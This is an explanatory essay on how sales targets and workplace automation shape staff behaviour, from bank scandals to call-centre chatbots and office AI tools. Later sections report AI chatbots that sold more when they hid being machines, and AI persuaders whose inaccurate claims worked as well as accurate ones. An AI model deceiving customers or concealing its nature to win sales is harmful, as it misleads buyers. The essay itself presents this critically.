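Sales targets in bank branches create what economists call a multitask problem. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays well for a task it can measure, the employee has a reason to take time away from the others. A bank can easily count the products a banker sells, but judging whether the advice suited the customer is much harder and may take years.

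Suppose a banker works eight hours a day and sells two products in each hour spent selling. For the first four hours of selling, the buyers want the products, and each hour is worth $50 to the bank. After that, most buyers will never use what they bought, and each hour of selling is worth $10. An hour spent working out what customers need is always worth $30, because well-advised customers stay with the bank. The bank therefore gains the most when the banker spends four hours selling and four hours working out what customers need.

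On a flat wage, the banker earns the same for selling as for giving advice and can follow the manager's request to split the day between them. With a bonus of $5 per product, an hour of selling earns the banker $10 more than an hour of advice, so the banker sells all day.

| | Flat wage | $5 per product |
|---|---|---|
| Hours selling | 4 | 8 |
| Hours advising | 4 | 0 |
| Products sold | 8 | 16 |
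| Value to the bank | $320 | $240 |
| Bonuses paid | $0 | $80 |
| Left for the bank | $320 | $160 |

A bank can double its sales and still be worse off, even before counting customers' losses. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly, provided the employee does a reasonable day's work without a bonus. They also considered separating measurable and unmeasurable tasks into different jobs, but that is difficult in a branch because the banker advises the customer and makes the sale in the same conversation. Developers have a similar problem when they train language models on a signal they can count.

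The threat of being fired works the same way as a bonus. A banker who could lose a job for low sales but not for poor advice is safer spending time on sales than on advice, so the small bonuses at Wells Fargo did not mean that bankers had little incentive to sell.

Measuring quality as well as sales does little good if staff can fake the quality measure or treat its minimum as the goal, and both happened at Wells Fargo. Tolstedt herself had written in 2004 that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". At one time, bankers got credit for a new account only if it held $100, so some moved $100 from another of the customer's accounts. The bank also surveyed customers about their experience, so some employees entered false phone numbers to keep the bank from reaching unhappy customers. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 numbers this way. The head of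 the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches above the minimum funding rate of 87.5% but not to aim for 100%, because that would mean losing sales.

### Australia and Canada

Wells Fargo was an extreme case, but inquiries elsewhere found related problems. In Australia, Kenneth Hayne led a royal commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to give evidence. Its *Final Report* (2019) describes firms that charged customers for financial advice they never received, in some cases after the customers had died. At National Australia Bank, staff submitted false documents to get home loans approved, in a scheme that paid outsiders for referring borrowers. Hayne concluded that firms' pursuit of profit and individuals' pursuit of personal gain drove almost all of the misconduct.

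The home loan scheme resembles Wells Fargo more closely than the advice fees do. A firm that keeps collecting a fee for nothing has a conflict of interest, but no employee needs a sales target for that to happen. The commission relied largely on case studies of known or suspected misconduct, which show that the problem extended beyond one bank but don't show how common it was among ordinary bank staff.

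The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada's *Domestic Bank Retail Sales Practices Review* (2018) reports on a 2017 examination of the country's six largest banks. Officials read more than 4,500 complaints and 100,000 pages of bank documents. They interviewed over 400 employees, from board members to front-line staff, and another 200 or more in 30 branches. They found that the banks' culture focused on selling and that controls against the risks of this were weak. They did not find widespread mis-selling, which they defined to include selling unsuitable products and giving misleading information. They left alleged breaches of the rules to a separate investigation.

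Most Canadian banks set sales targets so that about two-thirds of front-line staff would meet them. They generally did not dismiss those who fell short, although they still promoted the people who sold well. These targets were gentler than the American ones, which may help explain why officials did not find cheating on the American scale.

The multitask problem remained. A typical scorecard might give equal weight to sales and customer satisfaction, at 40% each. But the bank counted every sale, whereas only a few of an employee's customers answered the satisfaction survey, and some of those complained about matters the employee could not control. Many employees felt they had more control over their sales score, so someone who wanted a higher total would do better to work on sales.

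Seven years later, the Ontario Securities Commission and the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization published *Sales Culture Concerns at Five of Canada’s Bank-Affiliated Dealers*, a survey of staff who sell mutual funds in the Ontario branches of five of these banks. Of the 2,863 people who answered anonymously in late 2024, 68% reported feeling pressure to sell at least sometimes, and 35% often or always. Some 44% agreed that staff feared losing their jobs if they missed targets. Performance-related pay made up only about 10% of the average respondent's total pay, so here too the pressure came from more than the bonus.

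A quarter of respondents said that clients had at least sometimes been recommended products that were not in their interests, and 5% said this happened often or always. This does not mean that a quarter of clients got bad advice, because several colleagues could have seen the same case. The survey was voluntary, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer it. Respondents disagreed about whether the scorecards influenced which products staff recommended, with 40% saying they did and 37% saying they did not.

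Employees who felt more pressure were more likely to report unsuitable recommendations. The pressure may have caused the bad advice, but unhappy employees may also be more likely to report both. Some of the bad advice probably came from lack of knowledge rather than incentives, since 23% of those asked to define the management expense ratio, the yearly cost of owning a fund, got it wrong.

### What automation contributed

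The Canadian review best supports the idea that technology turned branches toward selling. Customers had moved their routine banking to apps and cash machines, so they dealt with employees mostly when they wanted a new product, advice or help with a problem. This let banks turn branches into what the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada called "stores". By 2017 most branch employees either sold products themselves or had to spot sales opportunities and refer customers to colleagues who sold.

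Automation gave tellers time to sell, but it doesn't explain how hard banks pushed them. Regions of Wells Fargo behaved very differently despite having similar products and the same national sales system. Arizona got a new head in 2007, who held several calls a day about sales and extended the January campaign through the year. Within two years, the region rose from last to first in the bank's sales rankings. In September 2012, Florida's funding rate was about 71%, compared with 77% for the whole branch division. The rate in Los Angeles was below the bank's average until 2009 and above it afterwards. Local economies might explain some of these differences, but automation probably doesn't, because the technology was much the same everywhere.

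Canada's mobile mortgage specialists are another reason to doubt that spare time was the main cause. Their banks hired them to sell, rather than moving them into sales after automating their other work. They visit customers outside the branch and are paid entirely by commission. A specialist paid 0.85% of the loan would earn $4,250 on a $500,000 mortgage, and would earn more by persuading the customer to borrow more. The Canadian officials considered these specialists one of the highest-risk groups.

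Computers helped banks pressure staff to sell. Wells Fargo updated its scorecards daily, which would have been laborious on paper. In Canadian branches, software could show an employee as many as ten products to offer the customer at the counter. Banks often set targets for following up these suggestions while also expecting staff to serve customers quickly. Someone who came in to cash a cheque might hear about a travel credit card and insurance for its balance from an employee with little time to explain either. This time pressure suggests that these employees were not selling to fill idle hours.

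### Removing targets and commissions

Wells Fargo announced in September 2016 that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches, and in January 2017 it introduced bonuses based on customer service. The bank reported that customers opened 44% fewer checking accounts in October 2016 than a year earlier. Some of the drop was probably in accounts that customers had never wanted, but the scandal was also driving customers away, so the drop can't be attributed to removing the goals alone. Allegations of misconduct against staff had already fallen from 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 to 958 in the first quarter of 2016, while the bank still had sales goals.

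The Canadian review suggested that banks might take back employees' pay for a sale if the customer never uses the product. This gives staff a reason to make the product look used. At Wells Fargo, staff got credit for an online bill payment account only if the customer had used it to make a payment, so they encouraged customers to make token payments.

Making advisers repay commission can also harm a customer who has good reason to leave. Some Canadian investment firms pay an adviser upfront when a client buys a fund and demand some of the money back if the client sells early, so the adviser loses money by telling the client to sell early. *Canadian securities regulators publish final amendments prohibiting chargebacks in investment fund distribution* (Canadian Securities Administrators, October 2026) announced a ban on this arrangement for publicly offered funds. It is too early to measure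 the effects.

Britain went further and banned fund companies and insurers from paying advisers commission for recommending their investments. The ban took effect at the end of 2012, under rules known as the Retail Distribution Review, and advisers then had to agree a fee with the client. Europe Economics (2014) reviewed the rules for the financial regulator in its *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review*. It found that sales fell for the kinds of product that had paid high commissions, and that product charges fell by at least as much as the commissions had been. The rules also required advisers to have better qualifications, which might have improved advice without the ban but would not explain why charges fell by that amount.

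The ban left some conflicts of interest in place. An adviser who charges a percentage of the money invested still earns more if the client invests a lump sum than if the client uses it to pay off a mortgage. Commission had also let people with small savings see an adviser without paying upfront. Critics of the ban objected that many of them would not pay a separate fee and would end up with no advice.

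The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, gave this objection some support. The share of advice firms that wanted clients to have more than £100,000 to invest rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Europe Economics had found that most advisers could still take on more clients, but they may not want clients with only £10,000 to invest.

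Several large banks also stopped giving investment advice to ordinary customers or cut it back. The ban was probably one reason, but Barclays had announced the closure of its branch advice service in January 2011, almost two years before the rules took effect. The regulator had fined it £7.7 million that month for failings in how it sold two investment funds. At least some of the advice that customers lost had been poor, and they had paid for it through the charges on their investments.

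## Call centres where software takes the routine calls

Banks added machines, sales targets and new products in the same years, so nobody can tell from their records how much of the selling was due to the machines. Call centres are easier to experiment on because a researcher can randomly choose which customers hear from a machine first. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, by Jia, Luo, Fang and Liao, reports such an experiment at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. The experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of what people do once software handles the routine part of a call.

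### An experiment in telephone sales

The company's agents rang people to find out who might want a credit card (lead generation), then tried to persuade those people to get one. The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers either to human agents throughout or to a scripted chatbot that made the first approach and passed interested customers to a human agent. They also divided the 40 agents into more skilled and less skilled groups to see whether the chatbot helped both equally.

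Random assignment helps distinguish better selling from talking to more receptive people, as long as sales are counted among everyone originally assigned to each arrangement. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 people are open to getting a card and that an agent can persuade 20 of them. An agent who calls all 1,000 sells to 2% of them, while one who talks only to the 100 sells to 20%, but both make 20 sales.

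With the chatbot's help, agents nearly doubled their sales of cards. The researchers also measured the agents' creativity as the share of customers' questions that fell outside the chatbot's training and that the agent answered successfully. Agents with the chatbot's help answered 2.33 times as many of these questions, and in the researchers' analysis this accounted for the whole increase in sales. That explanation is less certain than the increase itself, because the researchers could randomise the chatbot's help but not the agents' creativity. Interested customers may also ask more unusual questions, which would raise the creativity score even if the agents were no more inventive.

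Luo, Jia and colleagues report in *From Mundane to Creative* that agents without the chatbot spent most of their time trying to get through, dealing with people who hung up and having very short conversations. With the chatbot, almost every call was a real conversation. The more skilled agents liked this. They used what they learned from customers to write new sales scripts, and most wanted the chatbot to take on more calls. The less skilled agents had lost the easy part of the job and now faced one serious customer after another. They found these customers hard to persuade and reported feeling nervous and demoralised. Both groups performed better with the chatbot, but the skilled agents gained more.

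In an earlier version of the research, *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance*, Jia, Luo and colleagues reported a narrower result. Creativity rose only when top agents served difficult customers. The weakest agents became more efficient, but only with easy customers. The study had forty agents at one company, which is few to divide by skill and then by type of customer, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

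The agents in the experiment already worked in sales. The chatbot spared them the dialling and the hang-ups, so they spent more of the day persuading people, much as the clerk spent more of the week selling once software had taken over some of the transactions. Because none of the agents moved into sales from another kind of work, evidence of that shift has to come from support staff, whose job is to answer questions and fix problems.

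### Support staff who began to sell

Ikea is the best-documented case. Ingka Group, which owns most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021 to answer questions such as when a store opens. According to *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* (Zillman, 2026), Billie could help 47% of the customers who used it in its first two years and now helps 74%. Ingka retrained about 8,500 call-centre employees over two years. Some now deal with complicated queries, while others help customers plan a kitchen or living room and sell them the furniture for it.

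It is unclear how many of the 8,500 went into sales. In 2023 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported Ingka's statement that it had trained all of them as interior design advisers. Zillman describes a problem-solving team and a sales team but gives only their combined number. The problem-solving team also sells a little. Richard Richardson, who works in Sheffield, said the team's main goal was to solve customers' problems, but its members still ask callers whether they want to add something to an order that Ikea is already delivering free. Banks similarly asked tellers to sell to customers who had come to the counter for another reason.

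Sales through Ikea's remote centres rose about 16% in the latest financial year, from €1.08 billion to €1.25 billion. But in 2023 RTÉ reported that sales through the remote design channel were €1.3 billion. Either sales fell before they recovered or the two figures cover different things, so the recent growth is weak evidence of what retraining achieved.

The pandemic is another possible cause. It closed Ikea's stores, online sales rose from almost nothing to 30% of the total, and call centres received up to three times as many calls as usual. Even without a chatbot, Ikea would have wanted people who could sell a kitchen by phone. Billie's savings were also modest for a change on this scale. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* puts them at nearly €13 million by 2023. If an employee costs €30,000 a year, those savings would pay about 430 people for one year. Billie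 probably helped Ikea move people into sales, but rising demand for remote help seems to have mattered more.

Verizon, an American phone company, kept its service staff on the calls and gave them an AI assistant to find answers. Calls became shorter, and staff used the time saved to sell. Cai reported for Reuters in April 2025 that sales through the 28,000-person service team had risen by nearly 40% since the company began introducing the assistant in July 2024. Sampath Sowmyanarayan, who ran Verizon's consumer business, described the change as "reskilling in real time from customer care agents to selling agents". His description closely matches the claim that partial automation pushes people toward selling.

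The 40% figure is harder to interpret. Verizon announced it at a conference held by Google, which had supplied the underlying models, and both companies gain if the assistant looks effective. There was no comparison group without the assistant. Verizon had also improved its sales systems and changed its price plans as part of the same project, according to CX Network's *Verizon bets on AI agents to transform CX*. Any of these changes could have increased sales, and some customers may have bought by phone what they would have bought in a shop. The company lost 300,000 customers in the first quarter of 2025, but no evidence links that loss to the selling.

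Cox Communications, an American cable company, also plans to move its contact centre from "reactive troubleshooting toward active sales enablement", according to *Cox Communications*, a customer story published by Google Cloud, one of its suppliers. The plan includes a digital assistant for every customer, so software may end up doing some of the selling that the freed staff could have done.

### Moved, replaced or not rehired

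Salesforce has reported moving far fewer people into other roles than its chief executive, Marc Benioff, suggested it could. He once said that about half of its 9,000 support agents could move into work such as finding and contacting potential customers (Martin, *Half of Salesforce's 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be "Redeployed"*). By September 2025 the support team had shrunk to about 5,000, and AI was handling roughly half of customer conversations (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). The company said it had moved "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success, which helps customers get more from what they have bought.

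Even if 900 people moved and all of them came from support, they would account for less than a quarter of the 4,000 support jobs lost, and only some of them moved into sales. Salesforce may not have dismissed all the others. It told TechRadar, for *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, that it no longer needed to actively fill support posts when people left. The company has not published how many people were dismissed, left by choice or moved.

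CX Today's *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling* reports a larger figure. Benioff said that existing employees had filled 51% of the jobs the company hired for in one quarter, and that it had redeployed "thousands". But that total would presumably include an engineer who joined another engineering team, so it doesn't show how many support agents became salespeople.

IBM's sales force grew, but no one is known to have moved into it from another job there. In 2023, chief executive Arvind Krishna expected AI and automation to replace 30% of the company's approximately 26,000 jobs that did not involve customers, or roughly 7,800 jobs, over five years (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, IBM had replaced several hundred human resources employees with AI. Shibu (2025), in *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*, reports that the company used the savings to hire more programmers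 and salespeople, and that its total workforce grew.

Krishna described software engineering, sales and marketing as fields that need "critical thinking", according to PYMNTS's *IBM CEO*. IBM's work shifted toward selling, but the human resources employees apparently did not move into sales themselves. Finding out whether sales jobs have grown across the economy would require national employment figures.

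Klarna, a Swedish payments company, brought people back after automating customer service. In early 2024, its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, or 2.3 million in a month, according to CX Dive. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers could always reach a person.

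This was a small reversal. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna had started with two freelance agents and was still not replacing most employees who left. It hoped that more freelancers would eventually replace the thousands of outsourced agents it used. The AI assistant's workload also kept growing, and by early 2026 it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. Klarna wanted its human agents to handle difficult problems and important customers. They remained in customer service, and Klarna did not describe them as a sales team.

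IBM and Salesforce both sell AI products, so they benefit when their own use of AI looks successful. Any company that cuts support jobs also looks better if people believe the staff moved to more interesting work. The most useful figures are therefore those that count against a company's own account, such as the gap between Salesforce's 4,500 possible moves and the "hundreds" it later reported.

Large cuts appear to be less common than these cases imply. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders, and only 21% said their organisation had cut human agents because of AI. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that those organisations cut 16.7% of their agents on average, which is about 3.5% when averaged across all 275. Most of the other organisations must have kept their agents, but headcounts don't show whether those agents now sell, answer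 harder questions or do the same work as before.

EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) cites interviews in which call-centre workers told the broadcaster CNBC how AI had changed their jobs. Workers in some roles had more time for customers, while others had extra work correcting notes that AI had written.

Outsourced call centres have less reason to move their staff into sales, because the products belong to their clients. Many of these centres are in India. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* compares industry price guides and puts the full cost of a human agent there at about 8 to 20 rupees a minute, against 4 to 9 rupees for a professionally managed AI voice service. Human agents there increasingly handle the calls that the AI cannot resolve. An outsourcer could offer its spare agents to a client as a sales team, but only if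 the client wanted to pay for one.

### More support from the same staff

Employers can also use AI to get more support work out of their support staff. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, and compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. An employer could then handle 15% more problems with the same staff, or the same number in about 13% fewer hours.

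Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the telemarketing experiment, by contrast, the best agents gained most, probably because the software did a different job. The support assistant helped agents during the conversation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence that it also helped them learn. The telemarketing chatbot took over the easy part of the work and left agents to do the hard part without help. Retraining support staff as salespeople may have a similar effect to the telemarketing chatbot, because being good at explaining bills doesn't necessarily make someone good at closing sales.

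### Whether persuasion stays with people

Moving people into sales makes sense only while they outsell software, or at least sell enough to justify their wages. Evidence that software could match them predates modern language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a person or a chatbot. The calls were tightly structured. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

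When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was not human, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. For every 10 sales an inexperienced worker made, the chatbot made about 40 without the disclosure and about 8 with it. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same chatbot. In 2019 a company could therefore still have a good reason to employ human sellers, but more because customers disliked machines than because the software lacked ability.

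Current models have a much greater advantage, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

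AI did better than every group of human persuaders, even though the humans had good reasons to try hard. The best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and received £140 an hour.

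| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | Lead of AI over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent another eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their old conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. The coaching did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

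Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI was more persuasive because it wrote more and replied faster. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

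Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A company that rewards an AI for sales could therefore gain from having it make more unchecked claims about a product. A bank could similarly gain, for a time, from counting accounts that customers did not want.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average gift was 21.3 pence higher after a conversation with the AI and 6.6 pence higher after one with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was about three times as effective, although giving away part of a small bonus is an easier decision than buying a sofa.

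Five to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading matters less for selling than for politics, because a sale is often complete by the end of the conversation, but it would matter for a subscription or anything the customer can return.

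Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, who might do better than debaters or canvassers. The conversations were also between strangers, so the experiment could not measure any advantage a salesperson may have with clients who have trusted them for years. Phone calls would also reduce the AI's advantage, because it could not say 300 words in an instant. The result with the slowed-down AI suggests that it might then roughly match the best humans. Even so, an AI that matches a world-class debater gives employers a strong reason to hire fewer salespeople.

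*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* nevertheless classes high-value insurance sales as work that people will keep leading, because these sales depend on trust and fewer customers buy when AI leads the conversation. That may be true of expensive products for now, but the argument is weaker for cheap ones, such as the add-ons that support staff mention at the end of a call. These need little trust, and the seller's wage takes up a larger share of what the company earns from them.

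### AI sellers in use

Companies already use AI for parts of selling, especially those that people did not have time for. Salesforce lacked the staff to follow up with more than 100 million potential customers over the years, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. Its AI agents now respond to everyone who gets in touch and hand the conversation to a person when they cannot continue. Salesforce reports that an AI agent has contacted tens of thousands of these people and booked hundreds of meetings, very roughly one for every hundred people contacted.

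This is the same division of labour as in the telemarketing experiment, with software finding the customers and people closing the sale. It may also help explain why, as Burleigh reported, Salesforce was hiring salespeople in 2026 while it held other departments steady. If AI books more customer meetings than the existing staff can attend, the company needs more people to persuade those customers. That demand will last only while people close the sales. In an account of its work for the customer-contact company Entel Connect, McKinsey describes a system that finds sales opportunities in service conversations. Entel Connect plans to add a voice assistant that will contact the most promising customers and complete the sale.

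Answering questions can also increase sales without anyone's job changing. A large online retailer tested AI in several parts of its business in 2023 and 2024. Eve reports in *An online retailer added generative AI to seven jobs* that a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3% compared with customers who did not have it. AI-written titles for online advertisements did not help. The chatbot was available at any hour and in every language, so sales may have risen simply because it answered customers whom nobody had been answering. The increase does not show whether chatbots also steer shoppers toward particular products.

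Customers may mind AI less when they have made the call themselves. Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists, analysed more than 450,000 incoming calls to 503 of them. According to *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026), fewer callers hung up when the greeting disclosed that they were talking to an AI. However, businesses chose their own greetings, and those that disclosed the AI may have differed in other ways. The receptionists' settings explained only about 13% of the variation in hang-ups, most of which happened in the first few seconds. These callers also wanted something from the business, whereas the customers in the 2019 experiment had received an unsolicited sales call.

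Attitudes may also have changed since 2019. Sales fell less then among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They could not test this in their own experiments, because they did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

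Where customers still object to chatbots, a company has a reason to delay telling them they are talking to one. In the 2019 experiment, disclosing the chatbot later in the process reduced the loss of sales. The paper's abstract recommends this to businesses as a fortunate solution, but it works against customers who would not have bought if they had known from the start.

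## Offices and workforces where the freed time went elsewhere

Staff in bank branches and call centres are likely to move into selling, because they already talk to customers and their employer has products to offer. Many office workers never meet a customer, or work under rules that limit what their firm can sell. When software takes over some of their tasks, they seem to spend most of the freed time on other things, such as checking the software's output, doing more of the same work or taking longer breaks. Across the American workforce, sales jobs have been shrinking, although some broad measures of persuasion have grown.

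### What employers plan for

German tax firms do a lot of routine work that software could take over. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) tested how employers in these firms would respond to learning this. The researchers invited every licensed tax adviser in Germany to take a survey and analysed 1,736 responses from late 2024 and early 2025. Respondents first estimated how much of the core work in four tax occupations software could already do. A randomly chosen group then saw a federal research institute's estimates of the share of each occupation's core tasks that a computer could perform without help. These were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Almost everyone had guessed lower, and those who saw all four figures raised their own estimates by about 9 to 13 percentage points.

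Employers who came to expect more automation were also more likely to name new areas of responsibility for their staff. The increase was 4.8 percentage points for prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI), 3.9 for legal technology, 2.8 for quality control and 1.4 for compliance. These shifts are small, partly because nearly nine in ten employers named quality control even without the new information. The information had no detectable effect on plans to hire or dismiss people.

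None of the new responsibilities involves selling, but the questionnaire gave employers little chance to report any that did. Its options were those four areas and "other", with no mention of advising clients or finding new ones. The question also covered responsibilities that had emerged because of automation. Tax firms have always advised clients, so an employer whose staff were spending twice as long with them might reasonably have left that out.

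Other answers suggest that advice would become a larger part of the job. Roughly 80% of employers saw potential to automate tax filing and payroll accounting, but only about a quarter saw it for tax consulting. If software takes over the filing, consulting will make up more of the remaining work, just as selling did for the clerk whose employer halved the staff. Some employers said they still hired clerks because tax advice is a "people's business", in which clients want personal explanations and confidentiality. Such conversations can include persuasion, but explaining how to pass on a family firm is different from selling the client another service.

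In Germany, a government fee schedule fixes the price of many standard tax services, and professional rules restrict advertising. A tax firm that works faster therefore can't easily charge more for each return, and earns more mainly by serving more clients. If a return brings in €300 and software cuts the clerk's time from three hours to two, the clerk's hourly revenue rises from €100 to €150, provided the firm has enough returns to prepare. Employers seemed to expect gains like this. They already thought AI would raise revenue by about 12% and profit by about 10%, and learning about automation raised those estimates by 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively.

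German tax firms appear to be short of staff rather than clients. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and the law guarantees some demand by requiring a licensed adviser for certain filings. A firm with work waiting can fill the freed hours without persuading anyone. If it were short of clients, fixed prices could push it toward selling, because finding more clients would be its main way to grow. An accountancy firm that sets its own prices, advertises freely and competes for clients might use the time differently, so the German answers are a poor guide to professional offices in general.

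Ledingham and colleagues used a language model to redesign 10,000 British civil service roles. They chose roles in which AI could do a large share of the work but was much better at some tasks than others. The model removed the tasks it judged AI could do and replaced each with a new one. If this freed any time, the model proposed extra work to fill it. In a second version, the researchers required the extra work to be something AI could not already do well.

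| Kind of work | Before redesign | After redesign | After redesign, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30.0% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| Assurance (checking and oversight) | 8.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Answering enquiries | 10.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Stakeholder engagement | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Advice | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Time spent dealing with people hardly changed. About two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved reviewing or validating what an AI system had produced.

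The table shows a model's proposals, and no managers or postholders checked whether the new roles made sense. Even the "before" figures are estimates, because Ledingham and colleagues had no records of working time and assumed that duties listed earlier in a job advertisement took up more of the week.

However, the instructions clearly changed the extra work. When the model had to choose work that AI could not do well, tasks involving direct contact with people, such as coaching colleagues and helping people who use the courts, rose from about 23% of the extra tasks to 44%. The overall shares barely moved because the extra work made up only about 3% of all working time. A company that asked for work that brings in revenue would presumably get different proposals again, and Ledingham and colleagues note that private firms are freer to use the time that way.

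### What workers did with the time they saved

Studies of people using AI in their own jobs are more informative than employers' plans or a model's proposals, which may turn out to be wrong. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the experiment with the firms. Its software recorded how long people spent on each activity.

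Workers had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, an average that includes people who rarely or never used it. Those who used it in at least half the weeks saved about 3.6 hours. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues did, so they did not save the time by ignoring messages.

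The recorded activity shows no sign that employees used the freed 3.6 hours a week for selling. Time in meetings did not change, and neither the number of documents people wrote nor the time they spent writing them rose by a statistically significant amount. Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers had not changed the nature of their work or taken on new responsibilities. A large move into selling by video call would have increased meeting time, so the experiment is fairly good evidence against that. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of selling, because the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work. An email to a colleague about the budget and an email to a customer about a more expensive product looked the same in the data, and a visit to a customer would not have appeared at all.

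The firms had also given people a tool without redesigning their jobs. Each could buy no more than 300 licences, and only about 12% of the typical worker's close colleagues had access, which would make it hard to reorganise a department around the software. The Copilot experiment therefore shows what happens when individuals save time and their employer has not decided how they should use it. At Verizon, by contrast, the whole service team had the AI assistant and managers wanted them to sell.

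Some of the freed time may become rest. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) analysed a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers. People who had used generative AI in the previous week said it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between the time they saved and the change in their output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the benefit as leisure during working hours, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time at work.

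They suggest that salaried workers often have a fixed amount to produce, so they get a break if they finish early but gain little by offering to do more. That would also explain why bank staff with spare time behaved so differently, since a banker with daily sales targets could not treat a quiet hour as a break.

The Korean figures are rough because workers estimated their own hours and output from memory. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, which may reflect the difficulty of learning a new tool. Leisure rose by less than the reported time savings, so some of the time probably went to other tasks. The survey did not measure whether those tasks involved selling, but it found that sales workers used AI much less than office and professional staff, and that handling customer complaints was among the few activities that took longer with AI.

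Danish workers who saved time with chatbots seem to have used it differently, mostly putting it into other work, according to research by Humlum and Vestergaard that Henseke cites. About 8% of the chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, rising to 17% in workplaces where the employer actively promoted AI. Those employers may also be changing people's jobs in other ways, but the difference fits the Copilot results, in which a worker's firm was a better predictor of how often they used the assistant than their industry or previous working habits.

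Henseke's finding that AI had no detectable effect on European workers' tasks is quite uncertain. When Henseke compared groups of occupations across countries, the share of workers reporting new tasks was about 6.5 percentage points higher in groups where AI use was 10 points higher. Allowing for general differences between occupations and between countries reduced this to about 2 points. Henseke's method for isolating the effect of AI itself gave 1 point, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4.

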